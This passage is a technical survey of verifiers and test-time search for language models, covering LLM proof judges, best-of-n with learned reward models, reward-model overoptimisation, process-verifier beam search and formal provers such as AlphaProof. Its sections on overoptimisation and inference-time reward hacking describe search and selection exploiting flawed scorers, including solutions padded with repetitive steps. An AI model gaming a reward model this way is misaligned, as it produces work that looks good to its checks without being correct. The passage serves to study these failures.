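Mahdavi and colleagues therefore built a second test from 19 hard problems with numerical answers, using equal numbers of right and wrong solutions to each problem, so that a judge relying on topic or on the model's style would have a precision of 50%. Their judge, Qwen3-30B, had a precision of 60%. Training it on the human-graded proofs raised its precision on a separate set of 204 competition proofs from 23% to 54%. On the balanced test, its precision rose only to 63%, a change that could be due to chance. At 63%, the judge's acceptance multiplies the odds that a solution is correct by only 1.7. Mahdavi and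 colleagues suspect that the judge had mainly learned to recognise poor presentation, such as missing justifications.

The wording of the instructions mattered about as much as the training. On the 204 proofs, replacing a general prompt with a stricter one raised precision from 18% to 58% and lowered the share of correct proofs accepted from almost all to 87%. When Dekoninck and colleagues gave judges the official solution along with the proof, the changes in accuracy were small and not statistically significant.

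Judging has also become cheaper, so collecting several verdicts per proof is now practical. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) finds that the best inexpensive open-weight judges match frontier models on pass/fail agreement at 1–10% of the cost. Requiring a unanimous verdict raises precision but lets fewer correct proofs through than a majority vote does. Extra verdicts cannot correct a mistake that all the judges share.

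For problems with a final answer, the gap has narrowed largely because generators improved. Mahdavi and colleagues describe models as close to the maximum score on MATH, so choosing among candidate answers can add little there. The same has begun to happen with written proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced a correct proof for almost 83% of a sample of undergraduate competition problems in a single attempt.

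The loss remains large wherever correct proofs are rare. Suppose only 1% of a model's proofs of some theorem are correct. Even if a judge misgrades just 5% of correct proofs and 5% of incorrect ones, about the same error rate as the human graders, only about 16% of the proofs it accepts will be correct, however many proofs the model generates.

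## Why does best-of-n with a learned reward model rise and then fall?

A reward model learns from a limited set of graded answers. As best-of-n draws more samples, the answer it picks looks less and less like those graded answers, and beyond some number of samples a higher score can mean a worse answer.

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced GSM8K and trained a verifier to judge whether a solution was correct. When they used the verifier's scores for best-of-n on GSM8K, accuracy improved substantially at first, peaked at a few hundred solutions per problem, and then declined.

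### Measuring the decline without human graders

Measuring the whole curve requires grading the winning answers at many batch sizes, which is expensive with human graders. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with six billion parameters, the "gold" model, and treated its scores as the true quality. The gold model ranked 100,000 pairs of answers to general instructions. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those rankings. Best-of-n then selected answers by one proxy's score, and the gold model graded the winners. As the batches grew, the winner's proxy score kept rising, but its gold score rose and then fell.

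To compare how strongly best-of-n selects at different batch sizes, Gao and colleagues used the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average, over the winning answers, of the logarithm of the factor by which selection multiplied each answer's probability.

Let u be an answer's percentile when all the answers the generator might give are ranked by score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. A single draw is equally likely to fall anywhere in this range. The best of n falls at u with density n·u^(n−1), because any of the n candidates could win and the other n−1 must score lower. The average of ln u under this density is −1/n, so the average of ln(n·u^(n−1)) is

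KL = ln n − (n−1)/n.

The formula assumes that no two answers tie. It gives a KL of 1.4 for ten candidates and only 5.9 for a thousand, because KL grows with the logarithm of n.

The gold scores closely followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − βd), with d = √KL.

R is the winner's average gold score minus that of a single unselected answer, and α and β are positive constants fitted to each proxy. The curve's slope is α − 2βd, so the gain peaks at α²/(4β) when d = α/(2β) and falls back to zero at d = α/β.

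If the peak is at d = 2, then KL = 4 and ln n + 1/n = 5, so n is about 147. Cobbe and colleagues found a peak at a few hundred candidates, which corresponds to a d slightly above 2. The table shows the rest of the curve for a proxy with its peak at d = 2.

| Candidates | KL | d | Share of the peak gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 39% |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 83% |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 100% |
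| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 95% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 66% |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.0 | 0% |

The curve is so flat near its peak that any batch size from about 30 to 1,000 gives at least 95% of the maximum gain. Drawing twice as many candidates as the optimum barely lowers quality, although it doubles the computation.

Gao and colleagues chose the formula using batches of up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted the gold scores well for batches of up to 60,000.

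### What moves the peak

Larger proxies gave higher peaks, and α and β changed smoothly with proxy size. If β falls by a fifth, the peak in the table moves from d = 2 to d = 2.5. That takes about 1,400 candidates instead of 147, but the best gain rises by only 25%.

More training data also raised the gold scores and reduced overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training once on four times as many comparisons helped, but training four times on the same comparisons did not.

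The gold score peaked at almost the same KL with a generator of 6 billion parameters as with one of 1.2 billion, and the gap between the proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. Selection improved the larger generator's score less because its answers were better to begin with.

Gao and colleagues found a similar rise and fall when they trained the generator by reinforcement learning to maximise the proxy's score. Their fitted curve was d(α − β ln d). Training needed far more KL than best-of-n for the same change in gold score, so KL is useful for comparing batch sizes but not for comparing best-of-n with training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports the same rise and fall for methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. One of these methods, IPO, showed little or no decline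 with the largest generator in the study.

These results depend on using a gold model in place of people. The gold model and the proxies have the same architecture, so their mistakes may be more alike than those of a reward model and a person. The setup also leaves out any difference between the rankings people give and what they actually want. Gao and colleagues name this omission as the setup's main limitation.

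### How much harm can a given error do?

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove limits that hold for any generator and reward model on a single prompt. They define "regret" as the difference in true reward between best-of-N and an ideal way of answering. Their main bound depends on two quantities.

The coverage coefficient C measures how far the ideal differs from the generator, using the same average probability ratio that Mukherjee and colleagues cap at β. If the generator is right with probability p, and the ideal gives only the generator's correct answers in their usual proportions, then C is 1/p.

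The reward-model error ε is the root-mean-square difference between the score and the true reward over the generator's answers before any selection.

For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret is at most about

C/N + ε√N.

The first term, which shrinks as N grows, covers the risk that no answer in the batch is as good as the ideal. The second covers errors in the scores. Best-of-N makes any answer at most N times as likely as before, so if the average squared error is ε² over ordinary answers, it is at most Nε² over the winners. The winners' scores therefore differ from their true rewards by at most ε√N on average.

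With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the sum reaches its minimum of 0.19 at N = (2C/ε)^(2/3), or about 160 candidates. It is 0.31 at 40 candidates and 0.51 at 2,560. At 10,000 it reaches 1, the largest possible regret, so it no longer limits the regret.

This minimum is only a rough guide. Huang and colleagues prove a tighter bound for cases in which the ideal never makes any answer more than C times as likely, which includes the ideal of giving only correct answers. In that bound, the first term shrinks roughly like e^(−N/C), and the minimum for the same C and ε moves to about 50 candidates.

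They also prove a matching lower bound. For any N and ε in a wide range, best-of-N with some generator and reward model loses on the order of ε√N, ignoring logarithmic factors. The earlier case of one worthless answer in 10,000 that outscores all the rest shows how a small average error can cause a large loss. If the reward model gives that answer a score of 1 and scores the others correctly, ε is only 0.01, yet best-of-N selects the worthless answer in 63% of batches of 10,000.

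With 160 draws, the same reward model does little harm, because only 1.6% of batches contain the worthless answer. The worst case for 160 draws is a different model, for example one that overrates one answer in 160 by about 0.13. The lower bound therefore shows that ε alone cannot give a better guarantee, but it does not show that the curve for any particular reward model falls this way. Another model with the same ε might make all its mistakes on low-scoring answers, which are rarely selected from a large batch.

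A proxy reward model's average error may be more informative in practice than in the worst case. Gao and colleagues expected proxy reward models with the same error on held-out comparisons to hold up equally well under selection, regardless of their size or amount of training data. They found weak evidence for this.

The lower bound also implies that best-of-N cannot guarantee regret below the order of ε^(2/3), whatever the choice of N. A more cautious selection rule from the same paper achieves regret of order ε when C is fixed, so part of best-of-N's worst-case regret comes from its selection rule.

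### Noise, unfamiliar answers and rare large errors

Ordinary noise in the scores cannot make quality rise and then fall. Gao and colleagues consider a score that equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. If an answer's score is above average by some amount, its expected quality is above average by a fixed fraction of that amount. This fraction is the variance of quality divided by the sum of the variances of quality and noise.

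If true quality and the reward model's error have equal variance, half of the selected candidate's score advantage is real. Measured in standard deviations of quality, the best-scoring of 100 candidates has a score about 3.5 above average and a true quality about 1.8 above. With 1,000 candidates, these figures rise to 4.6 and 2.3. The gap between score and true quality grows, but extra candidates still help.

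The decline must therefore have another cause. Gao and colleagues expect that it comes mainly from winning answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may have learned to reward length. A large batch can then contain answers so long that the extra length no longer helps or even does harm. The researchers had seen very long answers become a problem in other experiments, but here they reached this explanation by elimination.

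Independent noise can also cause a decline if it is occasionally enormous. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study heavy-tailed errors, where the probability of an error larger than x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. They accept only answers that score above a threshold, as in rejection sampling, and raise the threshold without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed and quality has much lighter tails, the average quality of the accepted answers falls back to the average for all the generator's answers. If very large errors are rare enough, as with normally distributed noise, and quality has no upper limit, average quality grows without limit.

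The tail of the error also determines the limit when answers are either right or wrong. Suppose 10% of answers are correct, correct answers score three points higher than wrong ones, and every score includes a random error.

| Distribution of the error | Correct among the very highest scores |
|---|---|
| Normal | 100% |
| Exponential, with an average of one point | 69% |
| Heavy-tailed | 10% |

With exponential errors, a three-point advantage for correct answers makes any very high score e³, or about 20, times as common among them as among wrong answers. That advantage hardly matters when errors are heavy-tailed and can reach hundreds of points, so correct answers are then no more common among the highest scores than in the whole population.

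A simple case shows how such errors can produce a rise and fall. Suppose quality is normally distributed and scores are exact, except that one answer in 1,000 gets an error so large that it beats every answer without one. These errors vary so widely in size that if a batch contains several, the largest wins regardless of quality. The winner's quality then averages about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean with 100 candidates, 1.2 with 1,000, and 0 with 10,000.

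The decline stops at average quality, because selecting on an error that is independent of quality gives answers of average quality. Best-of-n can do worse than a single unselected answer, as in the earlier three-bin example, only if the highest scores go to worse-than-average answers. A reward model that misjudges unfamiliar answers can explain that, but heavy-tailed independent noise cannot.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat were roughly normal. The smaller model's scores for random strings of text were also roughly normal, but the evidence for the larger model on such strings was ambiguous.

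They then used an optimisation method to search for text with an unusually high score. The best result scored 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3 for ordinary responses, but Llama would produce that text with a probability of about e^(−1340), so best-of-n would practically never find it.

This evidence suggests that heavy tails are not the usual cause of the decline. However, the tests measured the distribution of scores rather than errors, and 16,000 responses are too few to show much about errors rarer than one in 16,000. Kwa and colleagues also say that real errors do not seem to be independent of quality, although several of their theorems assume they are.

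### When is a decline certain?

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call the rise and fall inevitable for a broad class of selection methods, including best-of-n. But their result holds only under certain conditions, and one part of it is overstated.

They describe a reward model by a function r(u), the average true reward of answers at score percentile u. The average true reward of the best of n is then the average of r(u) weighted by the density n·u^(n−1). They assume that r is bounded and identify four possible patterns from its slope at the two ends:

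| True reward at the lowest percentiles | True reward at the highest percentiles | Predicted effect of a larger n |
|---|---|---|
| Rises with score | Rises with score | Steady improvement |
| Rises with score | Falls with score | Improvement, then decline |
| Falls with score | Rises with score | Decline, then improvement |
| Falls with score | Falls with score | Steady decline |

The slope of true reward near u = 1 determines what happens when n is very large, because larger batches draw their winners from ever closer to that point. If true reward falls with score there, adding candidates eventually makes the winner worse. This may take a very large n, since a fall confined to the top millionth of scores would hardly affect the results for batches of a thousand.

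The slope at the lowest score percentiles is less useful. Best-of-2 beats a single answer on average exactly when true reward and score percentile are positively correlated over the whole range. A reward model can rank the very worst answers correctly and still have a negative correlation overall, in which case adding a second candidate lowers the average true reward.

Khalaf and colleagues also state that the curve has at most one turning point for any bounded r. A counterexample is

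r(u) = u − 0.5u^10 + 0.2u^100,

for which the average true reward of the best of n is

n/(n+1) − 0.5n/(n+10) + 0.2n/(n+100).

This rises from 0.46 with one candidate to 0.68 with seven, falls to 0.63 at around 57, and then climbs towards 0.70. True reward rises with score at both ends here, so according to the table it should improve steadily. The proof treats a function that changes with n as if it were fixed. A narrower claim holds for best-of-n. If r(u) rises to a single peak and then falls, the curve has at most one peak.

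Stopping at the first decline in true reward finds the best n if true reward has a single peak as the score rises. Otherwise, a larger n might do better.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Khalaf and colleagues repeated Gao's design with a public reward model as the gold standard and proxies with 44 million parameters. They trained the proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, in some runs with 25% label noise, and tested them on 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each. In some runs, the gold score rose and then fell. They note that if a proxy's scores conflict with the gold scores throughout, it is best not to select.

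A separate test used a proxy that was exact except among its highest scores, where a higher score meant a worse answer. Even when this affected only the top 5% of answers, best-of-n did clearly worse than a milder selection rule with about 50 or more candidates. In batches of 50, 92% contain at least one affected answer.

Huang and colleagues also saw the decline on mathematics problems when they used an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project to select GSM8K solutions from several generators. As N grew, accuracy rose above that of a single solution and then fell, while the selected solution's reward score kept rising. They measured accuracy against the correct answer to each problem, so using a gold model cannot explain the decline.

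Other curves flatten without falling much, like those that Brown and colleagues measured on MATH. Such a plateau can occur if the scores are calibrated, meaning that each answer's score equals its expected true reward given everything the reward model has learned. The winner's expected true reward then equals its expected score, which cannot fall as n grows. A decline therefore means that the winner's score exceeds its true reward by an amount that, on average, grows faster with n than the score itself.

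Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, use this property in a mathematical model of how far training data can take selection. True rewards in the model are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the reward model learns from M comparisons between pairs of answers. The gain from any selection method with a given KL is at most

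σ√(2 · min{KL, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

The first limit, σ√(2·KL), explains why Gao's curve initially rises in proportion to √KL. The second arises because M comparisons cover at most 2M different answers and provide no information about the rest. At best, the reward model can identify the top relevant answer among those 2M, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws grows only as the square root of a logarithm. Even with p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this limit from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. Once KL is large enough that the first limit exceeds the second, stronger selection cannot raise the maximum possible gain.

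Aouad and colleagues then tested the predicted effect of data on more recent models. The gold model had 70 billion parameters, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on up to 300,000 comparisons and measured best-of-N on 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192. When the labels had no noise, each proxy's highest gold score grew in line with √(ln M), which explained 99% of the variation for the smallest proxy and 97% for the largest. For the smallest proxy, growth in line with ln M fitted almost as well. The pattern held when about a third of the labels were wrong, although the fit was slightly looser.

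The gold scores were not exactly normal. For the four prompts the researchers examined, the distributions leaned towards low scores, so the law seems to hold even when its assumptions are not met exactly.

The law describes the height of the peak but not the fall after it. It could fit equally well if some curves were still rising at 8,192 candidates, so it does not show how common a decline is with newer reward models. The researchers also used the gold scores of the test answers to find the best N for each proxy, and a system in ordinary use does not have those scores.

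## Does checking partial solutions help or hurt as search grows?

A search guided by a process verifier can abandon bad partial solutions early and spend the computation on better ones. This often beats best-of-n when the budget is small. With larger budgets the advantage tends to shrink, and the search can even do worse than best-of-n, because the verifier can wrongly reject a correct solution at any step.

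### How a guided search works

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, describe a typical beam search for mathematics problems. With a budget of 16 and a beam width of 4, it works like this:

1. The generator writes 16 versions of the first step.
2. The verifier scores all 16, and the search keeps the best four.
3. The generator writes four different next steps for each of these, which makes 16 partial solutions again.
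4. The search repeats steps 2 and 3 until the solutions are complete or it reaches 40 rounds.
5. A vote weighted by the verifier's scores picks the final answer from the 16 candidates.

The score estimates how likely the generator is to reach the correct answer from that point. To train the verifier, Snell and colleagues had the generator continue from each step of a solution many times and recorded how often it succeeded. They had first tried a public set of steps labelled by people, but the resulting verifier was easy to exploit, even with best-of-n. They suspect this was because a different model, GPT-4, had written the labelled solutions.

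Lookahead search extends each candidate by up to k further steps before scoring it, so the verifier can judge where the candidate leads. This takes k + 1 times as much compute. Beam search permanently deletes the branches it rejects, while some other tree searches can return to them.

Checking partial solutions can greatly reduce the computation needed to find a correct one. Suppose a solution has ten steps, and each step is right half the time if the earlier ones were right. Only one complete solution in 1,024 is correct, so plain sampling generates about 10,000 steps on average to find one. With a perfect check after every step, the generator needs an average of two tries per step, or 20 steps in total. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) points out that the computation needed to sample whole answers can grow exponentially with their length, but grows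 only in proportion to length when sampling step by step with exact scores.

### What a wrong score does

If the verifier overrates a wrong branch, the generator wastes computation extending it. The search can still succeed if one correct branch survives and wins the final selection. But a beam has a fixed number of places, so four overrated wrong branches in a beam of four push out every correct one, and the search cannot recover them.

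Suppose a search has ten steps, and each step has a 95% chance of keeping at least one correct path if any has survived so far. The chance that a correct path survives all ten steps is 0.95^10, or about 60%. It falls to about 36% over 20 steps and 8% over 50. To reach 90% over ten steps, each step would have to keep a correct path about 99% of the time.

Running the ten-step search twice from the beginning raises the probability from 60% to 84% if the losses are random. But if the verifier consistently underrates the approach that a problem needs, the second run will probably lose it too.

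### Budget and difficulty

Snell and colleagues compared these methods on 500 MATH problems, using Google's PaLM 2-S* and budgets of up to 256 generations. Beam search clearly beat best-of-n at small budgets, but its lead shrank as the budget grew, and it often fell behind. Lookahead search generally did worst at a given budget.

They also sorted the problems into five levels of difficulty, based on how often the generator solved each one in 2,048 attempts. On the two easiest levels, beam search became less accurate as the budget grew, while best-of-n did not. On the next two levels, beam search was consistently better than best-of-n. Neither method made much progress on the hardest level.

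Snell and colleagues attribute the losses to search exploiting the verifier. Some searches produced solutions that ended in repetitive, uninformative steps, and others produced solutions only one or two steps long. Search can also help less on easy problems, because a few independent attempts usually include a correct one.

Choosing the best method for each level of difficulty nearly matched best-of-n with a quarter of the computation, for example 16 generations instead of 64. That comparison leaves out the computation used to estimate difficulty, which took 2,048 samples per problem.

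### Losing every correct path

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, measured coverage, meaning whether any correct solution survives the search. They used Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B on GSM8K and MATH. Some searches used an outcome value model, which predicts from a partial solution whether the final answer will be correct, and others used a process reward model.

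Guided search started ahead of repeated sampling but lost its lead in every setting as the sample size grew. Repeated sampling overtook it at a sample size of four with an outcome value model on MATH, and by 16 with a process reward model on GSM8K. For guided search, the sample size is the number of beams, and the search generates eight candidates per beam at every step. A search with 16 beams generates about as much text as 128 independent solutions, so a comparison at equal computation would favour repeated sampling even more.

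Drafting more candidates per beam did not help either, and sometimes made the results worse. In 77–89% of the failures with outcome value models, the generator had written a viable partial solution, but the verifier ranked it too low to keep it. The losses were greater on harder problems and on problems unlike the verifier's training data.

This seems to conflict with Snell and colleagues' finding that beam search helps on fairly hard problems, but the results may differ because they use different measures. Suppose a generator solves a problem 2% of the time, so 64 independent attempts have a 73% chance of including a correct answer (coverage). A verifier that accepts 90% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones would limit verified success to about 27%. Suppose also that a guided search keeps a correct path 40% of the time, and that nearly all its final candidates are correct when it does.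 Its coverage and verified success would both be about 40%. Guided search can therefore have lower coverage and still submit more correct answers.

Yu and colleagues also tried simple ways of relying less on the verifier, including choosing partly at random which candidates to keep. This sometimes saves the only viable candidate when the verifier always ranks it just below the cutoff, where a strict rule would discard it every time. They report improvements in the selection step, but these do not show how much more accurate the final answers would be.

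*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling* (2025) finds that neither beam search guided by a reward model nor tree search significantly reduces how often solutions reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, although a verifier that checks each step might be expected to filter such solutions out.

### Can random noise explain the decline?

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, argue that noise in the scores limits how wide a search should be. In their model, one of n candidates is correct, and its true quality exceeds that of the others by Δ. The verifier adds a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ to each score. The highest-scoring wrong candidate benefits from the largest of n − 1 errors, which is worth about σ√(2 ln(n − 1)). This bonus exceeds Δ when n is greater than

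1 + e^(Δ²/(2σ²)).

Dalal and colleagues call this the maximum useful number of candidates. It is between two and three if Δ = σ, about eight if Δ = 2σ and about 91 if Δ = 3σ. Small improvements in the verifier can therefore raise it greatly.

But searching beyond this number does not necessarily hurt. With Δ = 2σ and eight candidates, the correct one still has the highest score 71% of the time, compared with 12.5% for a random choice. The model also includes only one correct candidate, however many the generator writes. If the number of correct candidates grows in proportion to the total, normally distributed noise does not cause a decline, just as in best-of-n.

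The experiments tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 5,975 questions from ten subjects. At width k, the search generated k² candidates per step. With a process reward model, going from a single sample to width 4 raised accuracy by 3.4 to 8.9 percentage points. When the search instead favoured the text most predictable to the generator, accuracy hardly changed for one model and fell by 5.4 and 3.9 points for the other two. These drops could be due to chance, since results varied widely between subjects and runs.

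The search with the process reward model was still most accurate at width 4, the largest tested. Wider searches would have taken too much compute, since a run on one subject already took about a week on one GPU. The experiments did not compare the search with best-of-n at equal compute, so the gains may come partly from drawing more candidates rather than from checking them early.

### How small errors build up

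Rohatgi and colleagues study a different goal: producing the generator's correct answers in their usual proportions. Let V be the value of a partial solution, meaning the probability that the generator will complete it correctly. If the values are exact, the system can choose each next step with probability

(generator's probability of the step) × V(after the step) / V(before the step).

These probabilities add up to 1 because the value before a step is the average of the values after it. Multiplying them along a complete answer cancels all the intermediate values. The result is the generator's probability of the answer divided by the overall solve rate if the answer is correct, and 0 if it is wrong.

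With estimated values, the errors do not cancel in this way. Suppose each step is A, B or C with equal probability, and an answer is correct if it contains no C. A verifier that overrates partial answers ending in A by 10% makes the system choose A 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. Over 100 steps this adds about two As, which is well within normal variation. Over 10,000 steps it adds 238, when the standard deviation is only 50. The system's answers are all still correct, but they hardly overlap with typical correct answers.

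Errors can also lower quality. In another example, each step is 0 or 1, and the target distribution has 1s at 73% of steps. The verifier gives exact values but is always one step late, so its score does not depend on the current step. The system then chooses 0 and 1 equally often, as if it had no verifier. The late score shows whether the previous step was good, but a method that only moves forward cannot use it.

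### Going back a step

VGB, the algorithm that Rohatgi and colleagues propose, can undo steps. It moves at random through the tree of partial solutions. On each turn it stays put with probability one half, and otherwise moves to a next step or back to the previous one, with these weights:

- each next step: the generator's probability of that step times its estimated value
- back one step: the estimated value of the current partial solution

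If the values are exact, the algorithm is equally likely to go forward or back in the middle of a solution. Suppose instead that the verifier gives the current partial solution 0.6, but the possible next steps average only 0.2. When the algorithm moves, it then goes back with probability 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 75%. Low values for the next steps therefore count as evidence against the step before them.

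The main guarantee requires an exact check of complete answers and an estimate of every partial solution's value, accurate to within a factor of 1 + ε. The distribution of complete answers then gets as close to the target as desired. For answers with H steps, this takes on the order of H²(1 + ε)⁴ moves, ignoring logarithmic factors, so errors in the estimates slow the search but do not skew the final result. A run may stop at an incomplete answer, so the algorithm may need on the order of H runs.

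This slowdown can be very large. If a verifier gives a value of 1% to a partial solution whose true value is 50%, then 1 + ε is at least 50, and (1 + ε)⁴ is more than 6 million. If the verifier gives any viable partial solution a value of zero, the assumption fails. The guarantee also relies on an exact final check, which removes the source of the precision ceiling, so it does not apply when the final verifier accepts wrong answers.

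A second theorem assumes a limit only on the verifier's average error and does not require an exact final check. It guarantees that, after a number of moves that grows like H⁵, VGB gives most of the target's answers a probability not much lower than the target does. The average must be taken over partial solutions from the target distribution, but training usually controls the error over the generator's ordinary output. Rohatgi and colleagues construct cases in which a tiny average error on that output leaves the verifier useless for finding the target answers.

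In experiments, VGB often matched the target distribution better than step-by-step sampling without backtracking, though it mostly needed more computation. The tasks included balancing brackets, writing short Python test cases and writing sentences without the letter "e", but not the mathematics problems on which beam search loses its advantage.

Rohatgi and colleagues also show that beam search can fail even with exact values. For example, suppose an answer consists of 20 choices between 0 and 1. If the first choice is 1, the reward is always 1/512. If the first choice is 0, the reward is 1 when the last ten choices are all 0, and 0 otherwise. Answers that start with 0 have an average reward of only 1/1,024, so a beam search with any width up to 512 discards them all by the tenth step. It ends with a reward of 1/512, while sampling in proportion to reward averages at least a third. Beam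 search fails here because the values measure how well the generator would do unaided and don't account for later checks, which could have guided it to the full reward.

### How accurate does the verifier have to be?

*When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (2024) compared tree search with re-ranking, which chooses among complete candidates. Tree search needed a verifier that was at least 90% accurate for a decent improvement over re-ranking. With language models as verifiers, the gains might not justify the extra computation. The 90% figure is specific to the study's tasks and methods, since the harm from an error depends on the number of steps and on whether the search can recover.

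Even a verifier trained specifically for mathematics may not make tree search better than best-of-n. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* used Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct with its own process reward model. On 23 problems, tree search used more computation than best-of-n and brought no statistically significant improvement, although a sample this small could miss a moderate one. The reward model's scores were also poor estimates of the true values.

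Results may be worse for models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, as many current reasoning models are. *Challenges in Inference-Time Scaling with Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search* tested a search that explores more branches where the verifier is less certain. The search did about as well as beam search with ordinary instruction-tuned models, but with models trained by reinforcement learning it consistently got worse as computation increased. The uncertainty estimates had been accurate on data like the training set, but they became unreliable when the search reached partial solutions unlike that data.

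## Does search keep improving when the verifier makes no false acceptances?

If a verifier never accepts a wrong candidate, the precision ceiling is 100% on every task where it accepts at least some of the generator's correct answers. Verified success then keeps rising with coverage, because false rejections only increase the number of samples needed.

Suppose again that 1% of a model's proofs of a theorem are correct. With a judge that rejects 5% of correct proofs and accepts 5% of incorrect ones, verified success cannot exceed about 16%. If the judge still rejects 5% of correct proofs but never accepts an incorrect one, success reaches 62% with 100 proofs and 99% with 500.

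If a statement is false, every proof the verifier accepts is an error. A system that samples until the verifier accepts something will therefore eventually submit a bad proof, however small the false positive rate, unless that rate is exactly zero.

### What a proof checker certifies

In Lean, a user first writes the theorem as a formal statement, then usually builds the proof with tactics, small programs that turn the current goal into simpler ones. The tactics produce a "proof term", a data structure that contains the whole argument, and Lean's kernel checks that this term is a valid proof of the statement. For the theorem "if P and Q, then Q and P", the term is a function that takes a proof of P and a proof of Q and returns them in the opposite order. The kernel's check doesn't depend on who wrote the term or how plausible it looks.

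Acceptance means that the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms and any others the author has added. It does not mean that the statement expresses what the author intended, that an accompanying English proof is correct, or that the theorem is new.

A rejection is much weaker evidence about a statement than an acceptance, since the proof may have only a small error that is easy to repair. To show that a statement is false, the system has to prove its negation.

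### How far more search takes a formal prover

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for finding Lean proofs. A network with three billion parameters suggests tactics and estimates how many steps the proof still needs. A tree search uses both to decide which partial proofs to extend. The researchers trained the network by reinforcement learning on about 80 million formal statements, which a language model had translated from about a million problems written in ordinary language.

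For harder problems, AlphaProof also trains at test time. It generates many variants of the target problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and learns from its attempts to prove or disprove them. Yoshiyama and colleagues' training on invented programming problems is similar, but AlphaProof uses Lean to check every attempt.

Hubert and colleagues tested both methods on past non-geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and past problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. A TPU is one of Google's AI chips.

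| Average compute per problem | Method | IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU minutes | Tree search | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU hours | Tree search | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU days | Test-time training | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU days | Test-time training | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Success was still rising at the largest budget, but each gain took far more compute than the last. Going from two minutes to 12 hours of tree search used 360 times as much compute and reduced the share of unsolved IMO problems from 66.8% to 56.3%. If that share kept following the same power law, halving it would take roughly 20 billion times as much compute. This estimate is very rough because it uses only two points, but it shows that a prover may gain little from longer search alone.

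Test-time training did better because it changed the generator. With 100 times the compute of the 12-hour search, it cut the unsolved share of IMO problems to 46.1%. Another tenfold increase in compute cut that share to 41.7%. These compute figures exclude the main training, which took about 80,000 TPU days.

The gains also varied by subject. Hubert and colleagues report that a 360,000-fold increase from the smallest budget to the largest raised success on IMO algebra from 44.8% to 72.6% and on number theory from 38.6% to 75.7%, but on combinatorics only from 11.2% to 20.3%. The same kernel checked proofs in all three subjects, so the difference must come from the generator and the search, or from how hard it is to write such proofs in Lean.

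On Putnam geometry, success rose from 4.3% with two minutes of search to 39.5% with 12 hours, but was only 30.0% with 50 days of test-time training and 35.0% with 500 days. Such a drop can happen even with a sound verifier, because a different method can miss proofs that the earlier one found. A system can easily avoid the drop by running both methods and submitting any proof that Lean accepts, since the verifier ensures that the second method cannot replace a correct proof with a wrong one.

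At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof proved three of the five non-geometry problems after two to three days of test-time training on each. It did not solve the other two, which were both combinatorics problems. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, and their combined score of 28 out of 42 was in the silver-medal range.

Four of the five problems asked contestants to find an answer before proving it. For these, the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro generated hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. This is repeated sampling with a check that is sound for rejections as well as acceptances, because a disproof permanently rules out a candidate.

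Later systems have solved all or nearly all the problems on some of these tests. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam competition, and that AxiomProver and the open-source Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all 12. Aristotle, which combines Monte Carlo tree search with informal reasoning, performed at gold-medal level on the 2025 IMO. These scores do not measure how success depends on compute, and a competition that two systems have fully solved can't be used to measure it.

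The same pattern held on MiniF2F, an older set of high-school competition problems. Before the 2024 IMO, the best published result was about 43%. AlphaProof solved 96.3% of a corrected version with two TPU minutes per problem.

### Games have an exact result but a learned guide

The rules of a board game determine the winner of a finished game without error. AlphaZero, the DeepMind game-playing system that inspired AlphaProof, learned from these results. During a game, however, its search usually cannot reach the end, so it stops after some number of moves and relies on a value network to estimate each player's chance of winning.

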